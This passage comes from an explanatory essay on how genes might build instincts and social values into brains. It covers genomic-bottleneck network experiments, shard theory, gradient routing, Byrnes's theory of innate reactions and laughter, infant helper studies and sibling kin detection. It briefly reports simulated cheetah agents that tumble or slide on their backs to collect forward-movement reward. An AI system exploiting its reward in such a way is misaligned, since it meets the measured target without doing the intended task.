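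The large network for classifying handwritten digits had 636,010 adjustable numbers. The small networks that served as its genome and generated its layers had 1,973 in total, a 322-fold compression. With weights taken directly from this genome, the large network classified 94% of new digits correctly. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance, so performance depended on the pattern of connections and not just the range of values.

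| Task (ten categories) | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after full training, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When trained on pictures of clothing, a network that started with the digit genome learned slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. Shuvaev and colleagues suspect that digits were too simple a task to require any general knowledge of images.

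Transfer from photographs worked better. Starting with uncompressed weights learned from photographs cut the time to learn house numbers from about 20 epochs, or passes through the training images, to one. The compressed weights did just as well with 92 times fewer parameters. When the team transferred only the first layer, the compressed version did better, reaching 50% accuracy in 3.2 epochs, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed version. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. The early layers evidently held features common to many kinds of picture, while the last ones were specific to the original categories.

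On the photographs themselves, the network with weights from the genome started out performing better than one with random weights, but from there it improved along the same curve.

Compression also changed how a simulated cheetah learned to move when it was rewarded for going forward. Uncompressed networks often learned to tumble on their heads or slide on their backs, which earned about as much reward as running. Networks with 4.9-fold compression moved conventionally from the start and adapted faster to a 50% increase in gravity. A small genome may therefore favour ordinary solutions, although 4.9-fold compression is very mild.

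The strongest compression that kept nearly full performance was about 3,500-fold, on a video game, far below the brain's factor of 600,000. Larger networks may be easier to compress, because the number of binary digits needed to label each neuron grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, reaching 37 for a whole brain. But these experiments did not test networks near that size.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, June 2026) applied the idea to memory. In one task, a network read a stream of ones and zeros and had to report whether the last n digits added up to an odd or even number, for every n up to a limit. Each time it mastered one length, the researchers added a module with the same internal wiring as the first. A second, small network generated the connections between modules. With 80 neurons per module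 and lengths of up to 40, there are 38 × 80² = 243,200 of these connections. The number of values to learn grew with every added module when the connections were trained directly, but stayed nearly constant with the generator. The generated wiring also withstood random disturbance better in modules of fewer than 60 neurons. However, some generators took a long time to start learning, and the reduction in learned values was limited when modules were small.

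Both studies used gradient descent, which calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error, whereas evolution in nature works only by selection. Shuvaev and colleagues also copied learned weights back into the genome. They acknowledge that this is Lamarckian, meaning that offspring inherit what their parents learned, and biologically unrealistic, but they argue that evolution can reach a similar result in another way.

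### How learning can guide evolution

In 1896 James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning can steer evolution even though genes don't record what an animal learns. If an animal's genes bring it close to a useful behaviour, it can learn the rest and benefit. Selection then favours genes that bring its descendants closer to that behaviour. Through this process, which biologists call the Baldwin effect, a behaviour that every generation once had to learn can gradually become innate.

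*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulates an extreme case in which each animal has 20 possible connections and only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways of wiring them has any benefit. Each gene makes a connection (1), leaves it out (0) or leaves the choice to learning (?). The animal learns by trying random settings for the connections marked "?" until it finds the right wiring.

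Without learning, an animal with 19 of the 20 connections correct does no better than one with none, so selection cannot favour partial progress. Now suppose an animal's genes set ten connections correctly and leave the other ten to learning. If it tries 1,000 random combinations in its life, it has about a 62% chance of finding the right one among 1,024. One more correct gene halves the number of combinations to 512 and raises the chance to 86%, so selection can favour that gene. In the simulation, populations that learned solved the problem, whereas evolution without learning never did. There was little pressure to fix the last few connections genetically, because an animal could learn them in a few attempts. Partly learned behaviour can therefore persist even in an environment that never changes.

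Hinton and Nowlan chose a problem that was nearly impossible for evolution alone, and they accept that the effect matters little where evolution can improve a trait in small steps. They also note that their animals had to recognise the right wiring when they found it. This ability had to exist before learning could guide evolution. Some instincts may therefore have begun as goals that ancestors learned how to reach, with selection later building in part of the method.

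Information can also move out of the genome when a reliable feature of the environment replaces something that genes used to specify. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) calls this "developmental compression". Imprinting may be an example, since a chick's genes don't have to specify what a hen looks like if there is almost always one beside the nest.

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (August 2026) selected neural networks for their ability to learn. They trained each network briefly and selected the ones that did best afterwards. The offspring inherited their parent's weights from before this training, with small random changes, so no learned weights were passed on. One task was to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly and sing. After 4,000 generations,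 the untrained networks were no better at this task than the first generation had been. But they needed only 148 epochs of training to master it, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved this way.

Shuvaev and colleagues found the reverse with photographs, where inheritance raised the starting point but not the speed of learning. Ordinary networks learn to separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish, while Midler and Vazquez's evolved networks learned to separate all the levels at once. With 100 networks per generation and 100 epochs of training for each, evolution used about 40 million epochs, so it is worthwhile only if very many descendants benefit.

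The journal eLife called the study "useful" but its evidence "incomplete". One reviewer wanted a comparison with networks that went through repeated rounds of brief training and added noise without selection, to measure how much selection contributed. That would help, although the method can't be just one long training run, because the offspring never received trained weights. The same reviewer objected that passing on every initial weight is biologically implausible. It also means these networks had no genomic bottleneck. A second reviewer pointed out that Hinton and Nowlan had already simulated the inheritance of untrained starting conditions, and that later researchers had published very similar methods. This reviewer also suspected that the results depend strongly on the amount of training per generation, and suggested that evolution may simply have made the networks' internal representations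 of all the items more distinct from one another, which would make the items easier to learn.

*Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) adds the caution that, in all such work, assigning some changes to evolution and others to learning does not by itself demonstrate a Baldwin effect. Midler and Vazquez have good evidence that selection can improve a starting point for learning, but they did not show a learned skill becoming innate.

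### Compressed instincts or a compact reward system

The bit count is consistent with a brain that inherits compressed instincts and does many things well at the first attempt, and also with one that inherits a general learning method and a compact set of rewards, and learns the rest. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the genome as holding both innate priors and learning mechanisms, but we can't infer their proportions from the bit count. In *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, Khan and Venkatesan (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Zador, arguing that the bottleneck favoured highly trainable brains. Their paper adds little evidence because it is a broad analogy between brains and computer hardware, but its conclusion is also consistent with the bit count.

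Learning curves could help distinguish a compressed instinct from a good general learner. A compressed instinct should make an animal good at an ancestral task from the start but help little on unrelated tasks, just as the digit genome helped little when the network was switched to clothing. A good general learner should start badly but improve quickly, even on tasks its ancestors never faced. Prepared learning falls in between, since laboratory monkeys started without a fear of snakes but acquired it much faster than a fear of flowers.

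Experimenters could also block the reward signal while a behaviour develops. Deer mice should then still dig burrows of the right shape if they inherit a plan of the burrow, but not if they inherit only a preference. The test would be hard to do cleanly, because a mouse without normal dopamine signals might not dig at all.

Rewiring experiments test how specialised the cortex is. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues reported that they had redirected signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That area developed response patterns typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see, though not as well as normal. This is strong evidence against the idea that each area of cortex depends on detailed innate circuits for one sense. But *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that a brain's ability to rewire doesn't show that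 it had no wiring to begin with. The same paper cites newborns who can tell speech from closely matched artificial sounds, a distinction they are unlikely to have learned in the womb. The ferret result is also compatible with Zador's view that visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring, which he took as a sign of generic rules.

The mouse atlas that Marblestone cites suggests that the genome supplies more variety outside the cortex, and *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* finds more types of neuron in the lower part of the mouse brain than in the upper part. But a count of cell types can't show whether the genome is specifying rewards or ready-made actions, such as a mouse's defensive response to a looming shadow. To tell these apart, researchers would have to stimulate particular cells and check whether the animal performs a fixed action or learns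 to repeat whatever it was doing before the stimulation.

Evolution may also have specified what each part of the brain should learn and when. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Marblestone suggested that evolution built much of its complexity into loss functions, the quantities that training reduces, and that these differ between brain areas and stages of development. Such a brain would still be a general learner, and it would need more genetic information than a handful of rewards. But Marblestone also said that we don't know whether the cortex has one universal learning algorithm.

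The genome probably has enough space to encode the schoolgirl's wish for approval. A reward for acceptance could take very few bits if her brain already had a signal that could trigger it. Whether genes can locate such a signal among concepts she has learned is a separate problem.

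## How genes could attach motives to learned ideas

Genes can make sugar rewarding fairly easily because sugar acts on particular receptors on the tongue, and the nerves from those receptors run to a predictable part of the brainstem. No receptor detects a schoolgirl's standing among her classmates. She works it out from glances, remarks and who gets picked for games, and she needs years of learning before she understands what social standing is. A brain has to learn what status, betrayal and death are before it can want or fear them.

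In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described this puzzle to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He could easily imagine genes connecting dopamine neurons to a smell sensor, but found it much harder to imagine how genes could make people care about the result of a computation that occupies a large part of the brain. He felt strongly that social desires are built in and thought they had evolved fairly recently, but he knew of no good hypothesis for how evolution had built them in.

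### Turner's inaccessibility argument

Alex Turner, the co-author of shard theory, had argued in July 2022 that genes mostly can't do this. His argument starts from a problem in AI. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. It will probably learn what a tree is, but before training nobody can say which parts of the network will hold that concept, or in what form. So nobody can write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are. Turner thinks genes face the same difficulty with a human brain:

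1. Ideas such as death and status belong to a person's learned model of the world. This model is probably in the cortex, which probably starts with random connections.
2. Nobody could predict where and in what form a given brain will store an idea. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person.
3. An inherited circuit needs its input to come from a predictable place.

If so, genes can't build a circuit that fires only when someone is thinking about death. Turner draws the same conclusion about thoughts of family, cheating on a partner, and meeting someone with higher status. He makes an exception for the senses. Genes could connect a detector for cute faces to the retina, for example, because the retina's cells are in predictable places. He also accepts that genes influence the whole adult brain indirectly, by shaping how it learns, but he denies that they supply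 a dedicated detector for each important idea.

Turner presents three possibilities that together cover every case. Genes may have found a way to attach motives to learned ideas that AI designers can copy, they may have found one that designers can't copy, or they may not have found one, in which case most of the ideas people care about have no inherited circuit of their own. He favours the last. The list alone doesn't support that conclusion, which depends on his premises.

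### Can an inherited circuit find an idea?

The second premise is doubtful for at least some ideas. Face patches form in similar places in different monkeys, although genes probably don't specify what a face looks like. Perhaps the idea of a person also develops in a consistent place relative to the areas that detect edges and shapes, and an inherited circuit could connect to it there.

Turner replies that the brains of people born blind organise themselves very differently, so a circuit that checked the usual position would probably check the wrong place. If that circuit were what made people care about others, people born blind should care less, but they don't. Sutskever considered the same idea of a fixed location and rejected it because some children have half of their brain removed, and the functions of the missing half move to the other side. This rules out a single fixed location,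 but perhaps not a mirror-image pair. The argument from blindness is stronger, although it applies only to ideas that sighted people build mainly from vision.

Genes might also pick out an idea by example instead of by position. One critic of Turner imagined a genome that encodes a few pictures of trees. After the brain developed, some process would find the neurons that respond most to those pictures and connect them to a reward. For death, the examples might be what follows serious illness, what resembles dreamless sleep, and what leaves other creatures unable to do anything. The match wouldn't have to be exact, since even someone who believes in ghosts has an idea of death that covers the cases that mattered to our ancestors.

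Turner answered that illness and unconsciousness are also learned ideas, so genes would have to locate those first. Another defender of his view pointed out that adults often have to tell children that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. Anyone who wants to keep doing things also has a reason to avoid death, so no special circuit is needed. These answers work well for death but less well for ideas that have a simple sensory cue. A brain could store the face it saw most often in infancy, much as a chick learns its mother's appearance, and treat that face as family. Turner accepts that genes could arrange this, but doubts that this mechanism would locate the idea of "family" in the learned model.

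A technique from AI later persuaded Turner to take the possibility more seriously. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, a paper that Turner co-wrote, controlled which part of a neural network learned from which examples. An ordinary network passes an error signal backwards through all its units to work out how to change each connection. Gradient routing blocks part of that signal:

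D(v) = Σ α(v,u) × D(u) × ∂u/∂v

Here D(v) is the error signal that reaches unit v, and the sum runs over the units u that v feeds into. ∂u/∂v measures how strongly v affects u, and α is a number the researchers choose for each kind of example. If D(u) is 0.6 and ∂u/∂v is 0.5, then v receives 0.3 from u when α is 1, as in ordinary training, and nothing when α is 0. The network still uses all its units to produce its answers.

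In one experiment, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redrew the digits from those numbers. During training, corrections from the digits 0 to 4 passed only through the first 16 numbers, and corrections from 5 to 9 only through the last 16. A second network, given only the last 16, could redraw 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

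A language-model experiment by Cloud and colleagues is closer to Turner's problem. Whenever the next word was "California", they routed the middle layers' learning through only one of the many numbers that those layers pass to each other. After training, that number was also closely tied to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had never routed learning for those words. They call this absorption. In a simple game, routing worked even when only 1% of the training data had labels.

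If brains can do something similar, a crude detector that catches a few instances of an idea might be enough to make them learn the whole idea in a predictable place, so genes wouldn't need to provide a detector that recognises every instance. But in these experiments people chose the words, the places and the values of α. Nobody has shown that genes direct learning in the cortex this way, and Turner says only that it seems possible.

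The question is unsettled, and Turner has revised his estimates several times. In July 2022 he gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had found a workaround of this kind. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events at about 8%. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's criticism of the idea that pecking is innate. In October 2024 he raised it to 30% because of gradient routing. The reduction is hard to justify, since the early movements of chick embryos say little about whether genes can reach learned ideas. The increase makes more sense, because gradient routing showed that a method Turner had not considered can work, at least in artificial networks.

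The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected to the whole argument in October 2022. He wrote that a genome never needs to "scan" a brain, because mutations produce slightly different brains and selection keeps the ones that work. He argued that if genes could shape only what they can scan, evolution could not have produced a spine or a retina either.

Miller is right that selection needs no foresight, but this doesn't answer Turner, whose problem arises while a brain is developing. A spine forms in the same place in every embryo, so genes can rely on its position, whereas the idea of status may form in a different place in each person's brain. Selection can keep a circuit that finds the idea only if some mutation can build one. Miller's point still counts against ruling out messy solutions just because an engineer wouldn't think of them. He also cited twin studies that found political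 and religious attitudes to be partly heritable, but genes could produce such differences by adjusting how a general learner learns.

### Shard theory

If no inherited circuit can identify the idea of friendship, learning has to attach a motive to it. In shard theory's account of how this might happen, most of the brain's circuits start out roughly random, and genes supply a few crude rewards and a learning method. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, and gives the example of a friend's smile.

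Suppose the schoolgirl tells a joke and the girl beside her smiles. An inherited circuit responds to the smile by producing a reward. Her brain then strengthens the thoughts that came just before the reward, such as her decisions to sit there and to tell the joke. Researchers call this step credit assignment. It requires no information about where the brain stores the idea of friendship, because it strengthens whatever was active at the time.

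Over the next few months, the same friend smiles at the girl in the playground, on the bus and at a birthday party. Because the friend is present each time, thinking of her begins to make the girl more likely to choose plans that include her. This tendency is an early friendship shard. It strongly influences where the girl chooses to sit but has almost no effect during a maths test. As she learns more about other people, her idea of a friend comes to include what the friend would want. At 30 she might keep a friend's secret even though nobody will ever know and smile at her for it. Other shards, perhaps for money or a quiet evening, make her more likely to choose other plans, and what she does depends on which shards the situation activates.

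This shows how a reward for one thing can produce a motive directed at another. It is less clear why the motive should last. In the temporal-difference formula, the learned value of laughter fades to zero if the games stop for good. Keeping a secret brings no smile, so the motive to keep it should fade too. Shard theorists can reply that most friends keep smiling, which renews the motive, and that a habit of thought weakens only when acting on it disappoints. That is plausible, but the theory is mostly verbal and doesn't specify how fast a shard should grow or fade.

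The theory also has to explain why social motives develop so reliably. Sutskever said that even people with unusual mental conditions or serious emotional problems tend to care about their social standing. A few crude rewards could produce this only if nearly every childhood provides similar lessons. That may be so, since every child depends on other people.

Some neuroscience fits the idea of competing influences. In the lamprey, a primitive fish, different brain regions promote different actions, such as fleeing or attaching to a rock. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, hold all these actions back by default. The striatum, one of these structures, receives the competing signals and selects the strongest, and only that action goes ahead. This supports the idea that motives compete, but it doesn't show that crude rewards created them.

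### Innate reactions and learned predictors

Byrnes agrees with Turner that people learn their ideas from scratch, but he expects a much larger set of inherited reactions and has a more specific proposal for how ideas become attached to them. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint last revised in May, calls the problem of connecting the two the symbol grounding problem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, holds an enormous mass of unlabelled data. It might record that pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823, with no label showing that either pattern represents an insult or a spider. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has the inherited reactions but can't interpret the data.

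The steering subsystem does receive some sensory input of its own. Visual signals, for instance, reach the superior colliculus in the brainstem as well as the cortex. Byrnes thinks circuits there respond to simple patterns, such as something small and dark that scuttles. These circuits make mistakes, reacting to a harmless centipede but missing a strange-looking spider that keeps still. When such a circuit fires, the person flinches and their heart speeds up.

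This can't explain why someone flinches at the words "there's a spider on your back". For that, Byrnes needs thought assessors, which he also calls short-term predictors. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and tries to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem. When the prediction is wrong, the error changes how much weight it gives each input. The simplest rule of this kind is:

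new wᵢ = wᵢ + α(s − y)xᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if idea i is active and 0 if not, and wᵢ is its weight. The prediction y is the sum of the weights of the active ideas, and s is 1 if the reaction happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose α is 0.5, all weights start at zero, and a child meets spiders in a garden and a cellar.

| Event | Prediction | Actual reaction | Weight of "spider" | Weight of "garden" | Weight of "cellar" |
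|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the garden | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Garden, no spider | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Spider in the cellar | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cellar, no spider | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Much later | Correct | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rule picks out the idea of a spider without specifying in advance where the brain stores it. Byrnes adds that a thought assessor's output can trigger the reaction it predicts. Once the child has learned what the word "spider" means, hearing it activates the idea, the assessor predicts a flinch, and the child flinches.

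The proposal is close to the critic's suggestion of picking out an idea by example, with the innate detector supplying the examples. It also addresses Turner's case of people born blind. Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem has a signal for the presence of another person, which a face, voice, touch or gait can trigger. In someone who has never seen a face, voices and touch could train the assessor for that signal, wherever their brain stores the idea of a person.

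Byrnes can accept Turner's premises and still expect genes to influence quite specific values. But every assessor needs an innate reaction to predict. No innate reaction follows one's own death, so a fear of death would have to come from reactions to falling, suffocation or injury, together with an understanding of what death prevents. An aversion to betrayal is easier to explain, since betrayal often happens alongside anger or distress.

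An assessor could also learn the wrong thing. Suppose someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. If the assessor learned from whatever was active at that moment, thinking about Swift would start to make the person flinch. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem first forces attention onto the spider, which pushes out the daydream, and that this assessor learns only while the person is attending to what they see. This loosely resembles gradient routing, since an inherited signal controls what a particular part of the brain learns from.

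Byrnes uses the same devices to explain how we react to other people's feelings. An observer's assessor for stress learns from the observer's own body what stress is like. When the observer notices another person, Zoe, a signal that someone else is present briefly turns the observer's attention away from their own body. If the idea of stress is active at that moment, it is probably because Zoe looks stressed, so the assessor's output now reflects her stress instead of the observer's. On this account, innate social reactions can respond to what others feel but not directly to what they see or think, because the steering subsystem has signals for stress and pain but none for things like saxophones. Byrnes derives rewards for sympathy and approval from this mechanism.

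### Laughter, from tickling to jokes

Byrnes worked out an explanation of laughter, as an easier case, before he tried to explain compassion or status. *A Theory of Laughter* starts from the old idea that laughter signals play. Young animals practise fighting and chasing in play, and a signal that the fight isn't real makes a real fight less likely. *Laughing, Tickling, and the Evolution of Speech and Self* traces the sound of laughter to the laboured breathing of rough play, which can still be heard in the panting laugh of chimpanzees.

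Byrnes proposes a simple inherited rule that the hypothalamus and brainstem produce laughter when they receive some evidence of danger and, at the same time, stronger evidence of safety. "Danger" means signals that raise the heart rate, and "safety" means signals that calm the body, whatever the person consciously believes.

Tickling needs little learning. A sudden touch on a vulnerable place such as the neck causes a startle, which provides the evidence of danger, and the company of someone trusted provides the evidence of safety. People can't tickle themselves because their own touch doesn't startle them. If the tickler is frightening, or the tickling becomes too intense, the evidence of safety disappears and the laughter stops.

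As a child grows, learned ideas begin to trigger the same two signals. An awkward question can make the heart race just like a sudden touch, because assessors have learned to predict the body's reaction. This may be why so much laughter has nothing to do with jokes. The psychologist Robert Provine's assistants listened to people talking in public and judged only 10% to 20% of the remarks just before a laugh to be even remotely funny. Typical remarks before a laugh were "I'll see you guys later!" and "Can I join you?"

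Byrnes illustrates his account of jokes with one that came first in a survey of the world's funniest. A hunter phones the emergency services because his friend has collapsed and seems to be dead. The operator tells him to make sure his friend is dead, and a shot rings out. To someone calling for help, the instruction means check for signs of life, but to a hunter it means finish him off. Byrnes suggests that the emergency raises the listener's heart rate, while the thought of an ordinary hunt signals safety. Thoughts can change several times a second, but bodily arousal takes a second or two to fade. When the listener switches between the two meanings, arousal and the safety signal are therefore present together, and the listener laughs.

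Byrnes's explanation of tickling is quite convincing, but his explanation of jokes is too flexible. One reader pointed out that a car braking just in time to miss a pedestrian involves danger and then relief but isn't funny. Byrnes replied that the evidence of safety is missing or arrives too late to overlap with the danger. That may be true, but since nobody has measured either signal, a similar reply could answer almost any counterexample. Byrnes expects readers to accuse him of special pleading and says the charge is fair. He has also dropped the rule's original requirement for evidence of a social situation, because it seemed to predict that autistic people would never laugh.

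### What neuroscience supports

Evidence from rats supports parts of the theory of laughter. Rats make ultrasonic chirps when they play or when people tickle them, and in 2023 Gloveli and colleagues found that a part of the midbrain, the lateral periaqueductal gray, is involved. Rats play in much the same way after surgeons remove their cortex, so the drive to play doesn't depend on it. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that researchers have found the circuits that detect the right mix of danger and safety, but Byrnes says he can't identify the neurons that apply the rule. Damage to one group of neurons in the hypothalamus, the parvafox nucleus, reduced rats' chirps more than tenfold. Byrnes thinks this group probably controls defence, and that the damage may have removed the danger signal or accidentally destroyed neurons nearby. He suggests tracing the inputs to the midbrain's laughter area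 and testing the neurons they come from.

The variety of cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem supports the general scheme, as do the fruit fly's many kinds of dopamine neuron. A computer model also shows that an innate cue can lead a learner to fairly abstract ideas. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), whose work Asterisk describes, gave a system a built-in sensitivity to one object making another move, and the system used these events as labels for learning to recognise hands. With an innate face detector as well, it could then learn to tell where people were looking, on the assumption that eyes tend to follow hands. The model shows that this kind of learning is possible, but it doesn't show that babies learn this way.

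Byrnes is least sure of the social parts. In the forum version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he considers innate detectors and learned predictors "rock-solid", feels fairly good about the role of attention, and calls his specific social circuits speculative and at best oversimplified. The signal for another person is still conjecture, and he guesses that it lies in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus. To find it, he would first locate an innate face detector, then trace where it sends its output and study each target.

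Brain maps could speed up this search. Marblestone told Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that he proposes mapping every connection in a whole mouse brain, in the human steering subsystem, and in the brains of several mammals with different social instincts. An estimate from a year or two earlier put the cost of the first complete mouse map at several billion dollars. E11 Bio, a non-profit that Marblestone's organisation supports, hopes to cut this to the low tens of millions. Marblestone thinks a concerted programme would cost between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars. The maps would show roughly how many separate signals leave the steering subsystem, which would favour Byrnes if there were hundreds of dedicated social pathways and shard theory if there were only a handful.

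A map can't show what a pathway teaches, so testing the central claim also requires an experiment. Researchers could stimulate the signal they suspect indicates another animal's presence each time a mouse smells a neutral odour. If Byrnes is right, the odour alone should eventually trigger that signal, unless the researchers blocked the assessor's teaching signal during training.

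## Evidence for built-in values in infants, siblings and twins

Tracing a social motive to particular cells is slow, so most researchers looking for built-in values have studied behaviour instead. They have tested infants who have had little time to learn, asked people how they feel about siblings and childhood companions, and measured how similar twins are.

### Infants who watch helping and hindering

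In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a play whose characters were wooden shapes with large eyes. A climber tried twice to get up a hill and slid back each time. On the third try, a helper pushed it to the top or a hinderer pushed it to the bottom. The infants watched both versions repeatedly and then could reach for either the helper or the hinderer. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. Hamlin and her colleagues concluded that the capacity to evaluate others by their behavior is "universal and unlearned".

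The helper had done nothing for the infants, so they had no obvious reward to learn from. But by six months, infants have had plenty of experience of adults bringing them what they want, so even a very reliable preference could be a learned liking for anyone who acts as a parent does. The experiment therefore could not show that the preference was unlearned.

Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, offered an explanation that doesn't involve social judgement. In the original play, the climber bounced with a rattle when it reached the top of the hill but lay still at the bottom. Infants might like the bounce and reach for whichever shape goes with it. Scarf and colleagues varied where the climber bounced and tested 16 ten-month-olds with each version.

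| When the climber bounced | Infants who chose the helper |
|---|---|
| Only at the top, after help | 12 of 16 |
| Only at the bottom, after hindrance | 4 of 16 |
| In both places | 8 of 16 |

They also removed the bounce and offered infants a choice between the helper and a neutral shape that hadn't touched the climber. Seven of eight infants chose the neutral shape, as if they disliked the collision between helper and climber. The groups were small, and infants choosing at random would produce a split of at least 12 to 4 in a given direction about 4% of the time. Hamlin has disputed the explanation. Still, the infants' choices changed with the bounce, which a preference for helpers doesn't predict.

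Later teams had trouble finding the preference at all. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animations from Hamlin's laboratory in which the climber came to rest at the end of both versions. They sent Hamlin recordings of their pilot sessions and waited for her approval before starting the study. Of 32 infants, 16 chose the helper. Hamlin's laboratory had got 23 of 32 with the same animations, though samples of this size can differ that much by chance. Schlingloff and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 26 studies, which found an overall preference for helpful characters but larger effects in work by Hamlin and her collaborators than in other work. According to the meta-analysis, some failures to find the preference had probably gone unpublished.

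*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca et al., 2025) reports a much larger test, in which 37 laboratories on five continents followed one preregistered procedure. They tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months and could use the data from 567. In the social version, 49.34% chose the helper. In a control version, the characters pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, and 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance or from the other. If about half the infants saw each version, the margin of error on the first figure is roughly six percentage points, which rules out a preference anywhere near the original 93% for this procedure. A slight preference, or one that develops later, remains possible.

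Supporters of early social evaluation can also cite studies that use other scenes and measures. In Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, infants watched recorded puppet shows at home over a video call. A puppet lost its ball, and another puppet either gave it back or took it away. The infants looked longer at the helper afterwards. But when each puppet acted out of character once in five episodes, infants showed mixed signs of a preference if the odd act came last and none if it came first. Longer looking is harder to interpret than reaching, since people look longer at things for many reasons besides liking them.

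Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, studied what infants expect a helper to do next. Each experiment included 52 infants aged 14 and 15 months. The infants first saw one character help a second push a boulder uphill, while a third pushed it back down. Then a wall blocked the second character's path. Infants looked for an average of 20.9 seconds when the former hinderer moved the wall and 17.2 seconds when the former helper did, which suggests that the hinderer's kindness surprised them. When the character behind the wall was a stranger, the averages were 19.4 and 19.6 seconds. The infants seemed to have learned that the helper cared about one particular character, not that it was generally kind.

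That result counts against the idea that infants sort people into good and bad, although Woo and colleagues cite several studies in which infants did carry their expectations over to new recipients. In another experiment by Pepe and colleagues, both the old recipient and a stranger needed help, and infants showed no sign of expecting the helper to favour its old recipient. This is hard to explain in terms of relationships. The team suggests that the infants were interested in either choice because each revealed whom the helper cared about more. To test this, they showed infants a helper who chose B over A and C over B, then had to choose between A and C. They conclude that infants use such choices to judge how strong a relationship is.

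An inborn moral sense would need at least three parts: noticing who helps whom, preferring those who help, and judging hindrance to be wrong. There is reasonable evidence that infants early in their second year can notice who helps whom. The evidence that infants prefer helpers is poor in the procedure that made the claim famous and mixed elsewhere. None of these experiments measured whether infants judge hindrance to be wrong. A schoolgirl who quickly works out which classmates look after each other may be using an ability that appears early in life, but that ability doesn't determine whose side she takes.

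### Siblings and the people one grows up with

Trial and error would be too slow to teach people to avoid sibling mating. In 1891, the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people have an innate aversion to sex with anyone they lived very closely with from early childhood. An instinct can't detect kinship itself, he argued, but for most of history the children who grew up in the same home were usually siblings. The aversion and the cue that triggers it would be built in, and experience would determine whom the aversion is directed at, much as a chick's experience determines which object it follows.

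Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, developed this into a more detailed model, proposing that the brain keeps a "kinship index" for each familiar person, an unconscious estimate of how closely related that person is. In this model, a high index makes people more willing to help that person and less willing to have sex with them. The index depends on two cues. One is seeing your own mother care for a newborn, who is then almost certainly your sibling. A younger child can't have seen an older one as a newborn, so it has to rely on the other cue, the number of years they lived together while their parents were raising them. The researchers argue that natural selection must have specified these cues, because a child could learn which signs go with kinship only if it already knew who its kin were.

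They tested the model on more than 600 people, asking how much they helped a particular sibling, how disgusting they found the idea of sex with that sibling, and how wrong they thought incest between other people was. Among people asked about an older sibling, those who had spent more years with that sibling reported helping them more, felt more disgust and condemned incest more strongly.

Among 128 pairs in which the subject was the older sibling, the maternal cue had a correlation of 0.32 with helping, and years together had a correlation of 0.24. But the two cues also go together, with a correlation of 0.66, so either one might be borrowing its effect from the other. A partial correlation removes the overlap. With M for the maternal cue, Y for years together and H for helping, it is:

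r(M,H given Y) = [r(M,H) − r(Y,H) × r(M,Y)] / √{[1 − r(Y,H)²] × [1 − r(M,Y)²]}

The numerator is 0.32 − 0.24 × 0.66 = 0.16 and the denominator is about 0.73, so the maternal cue keeps a correlation of 0.22. Swapping M and Y lowers the correlation for years together to 0.04. So the years seem to matter only when the better cue is missing, as the model predicts. The effects are modest, though, since even the uncorrected correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in helping.

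Close or religious families might produce both more helping and more disapproval of incest. Lieberman and colleagues checked this with same-sex siblings. Years spent with a sister predicted how strongly a man condemned incest, but years spent with a brother did not. The test is clever, but the same-sex group had only 30 people. The team also found that years together predicted helping and aversion even when subjects believed the sibling was adopted or a step-sibling, so the effect doesn't depend on believing the sibling is a genetic relative. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* similarly found that living together mattered more than genetic relatedness for how siblings in blended families got on.

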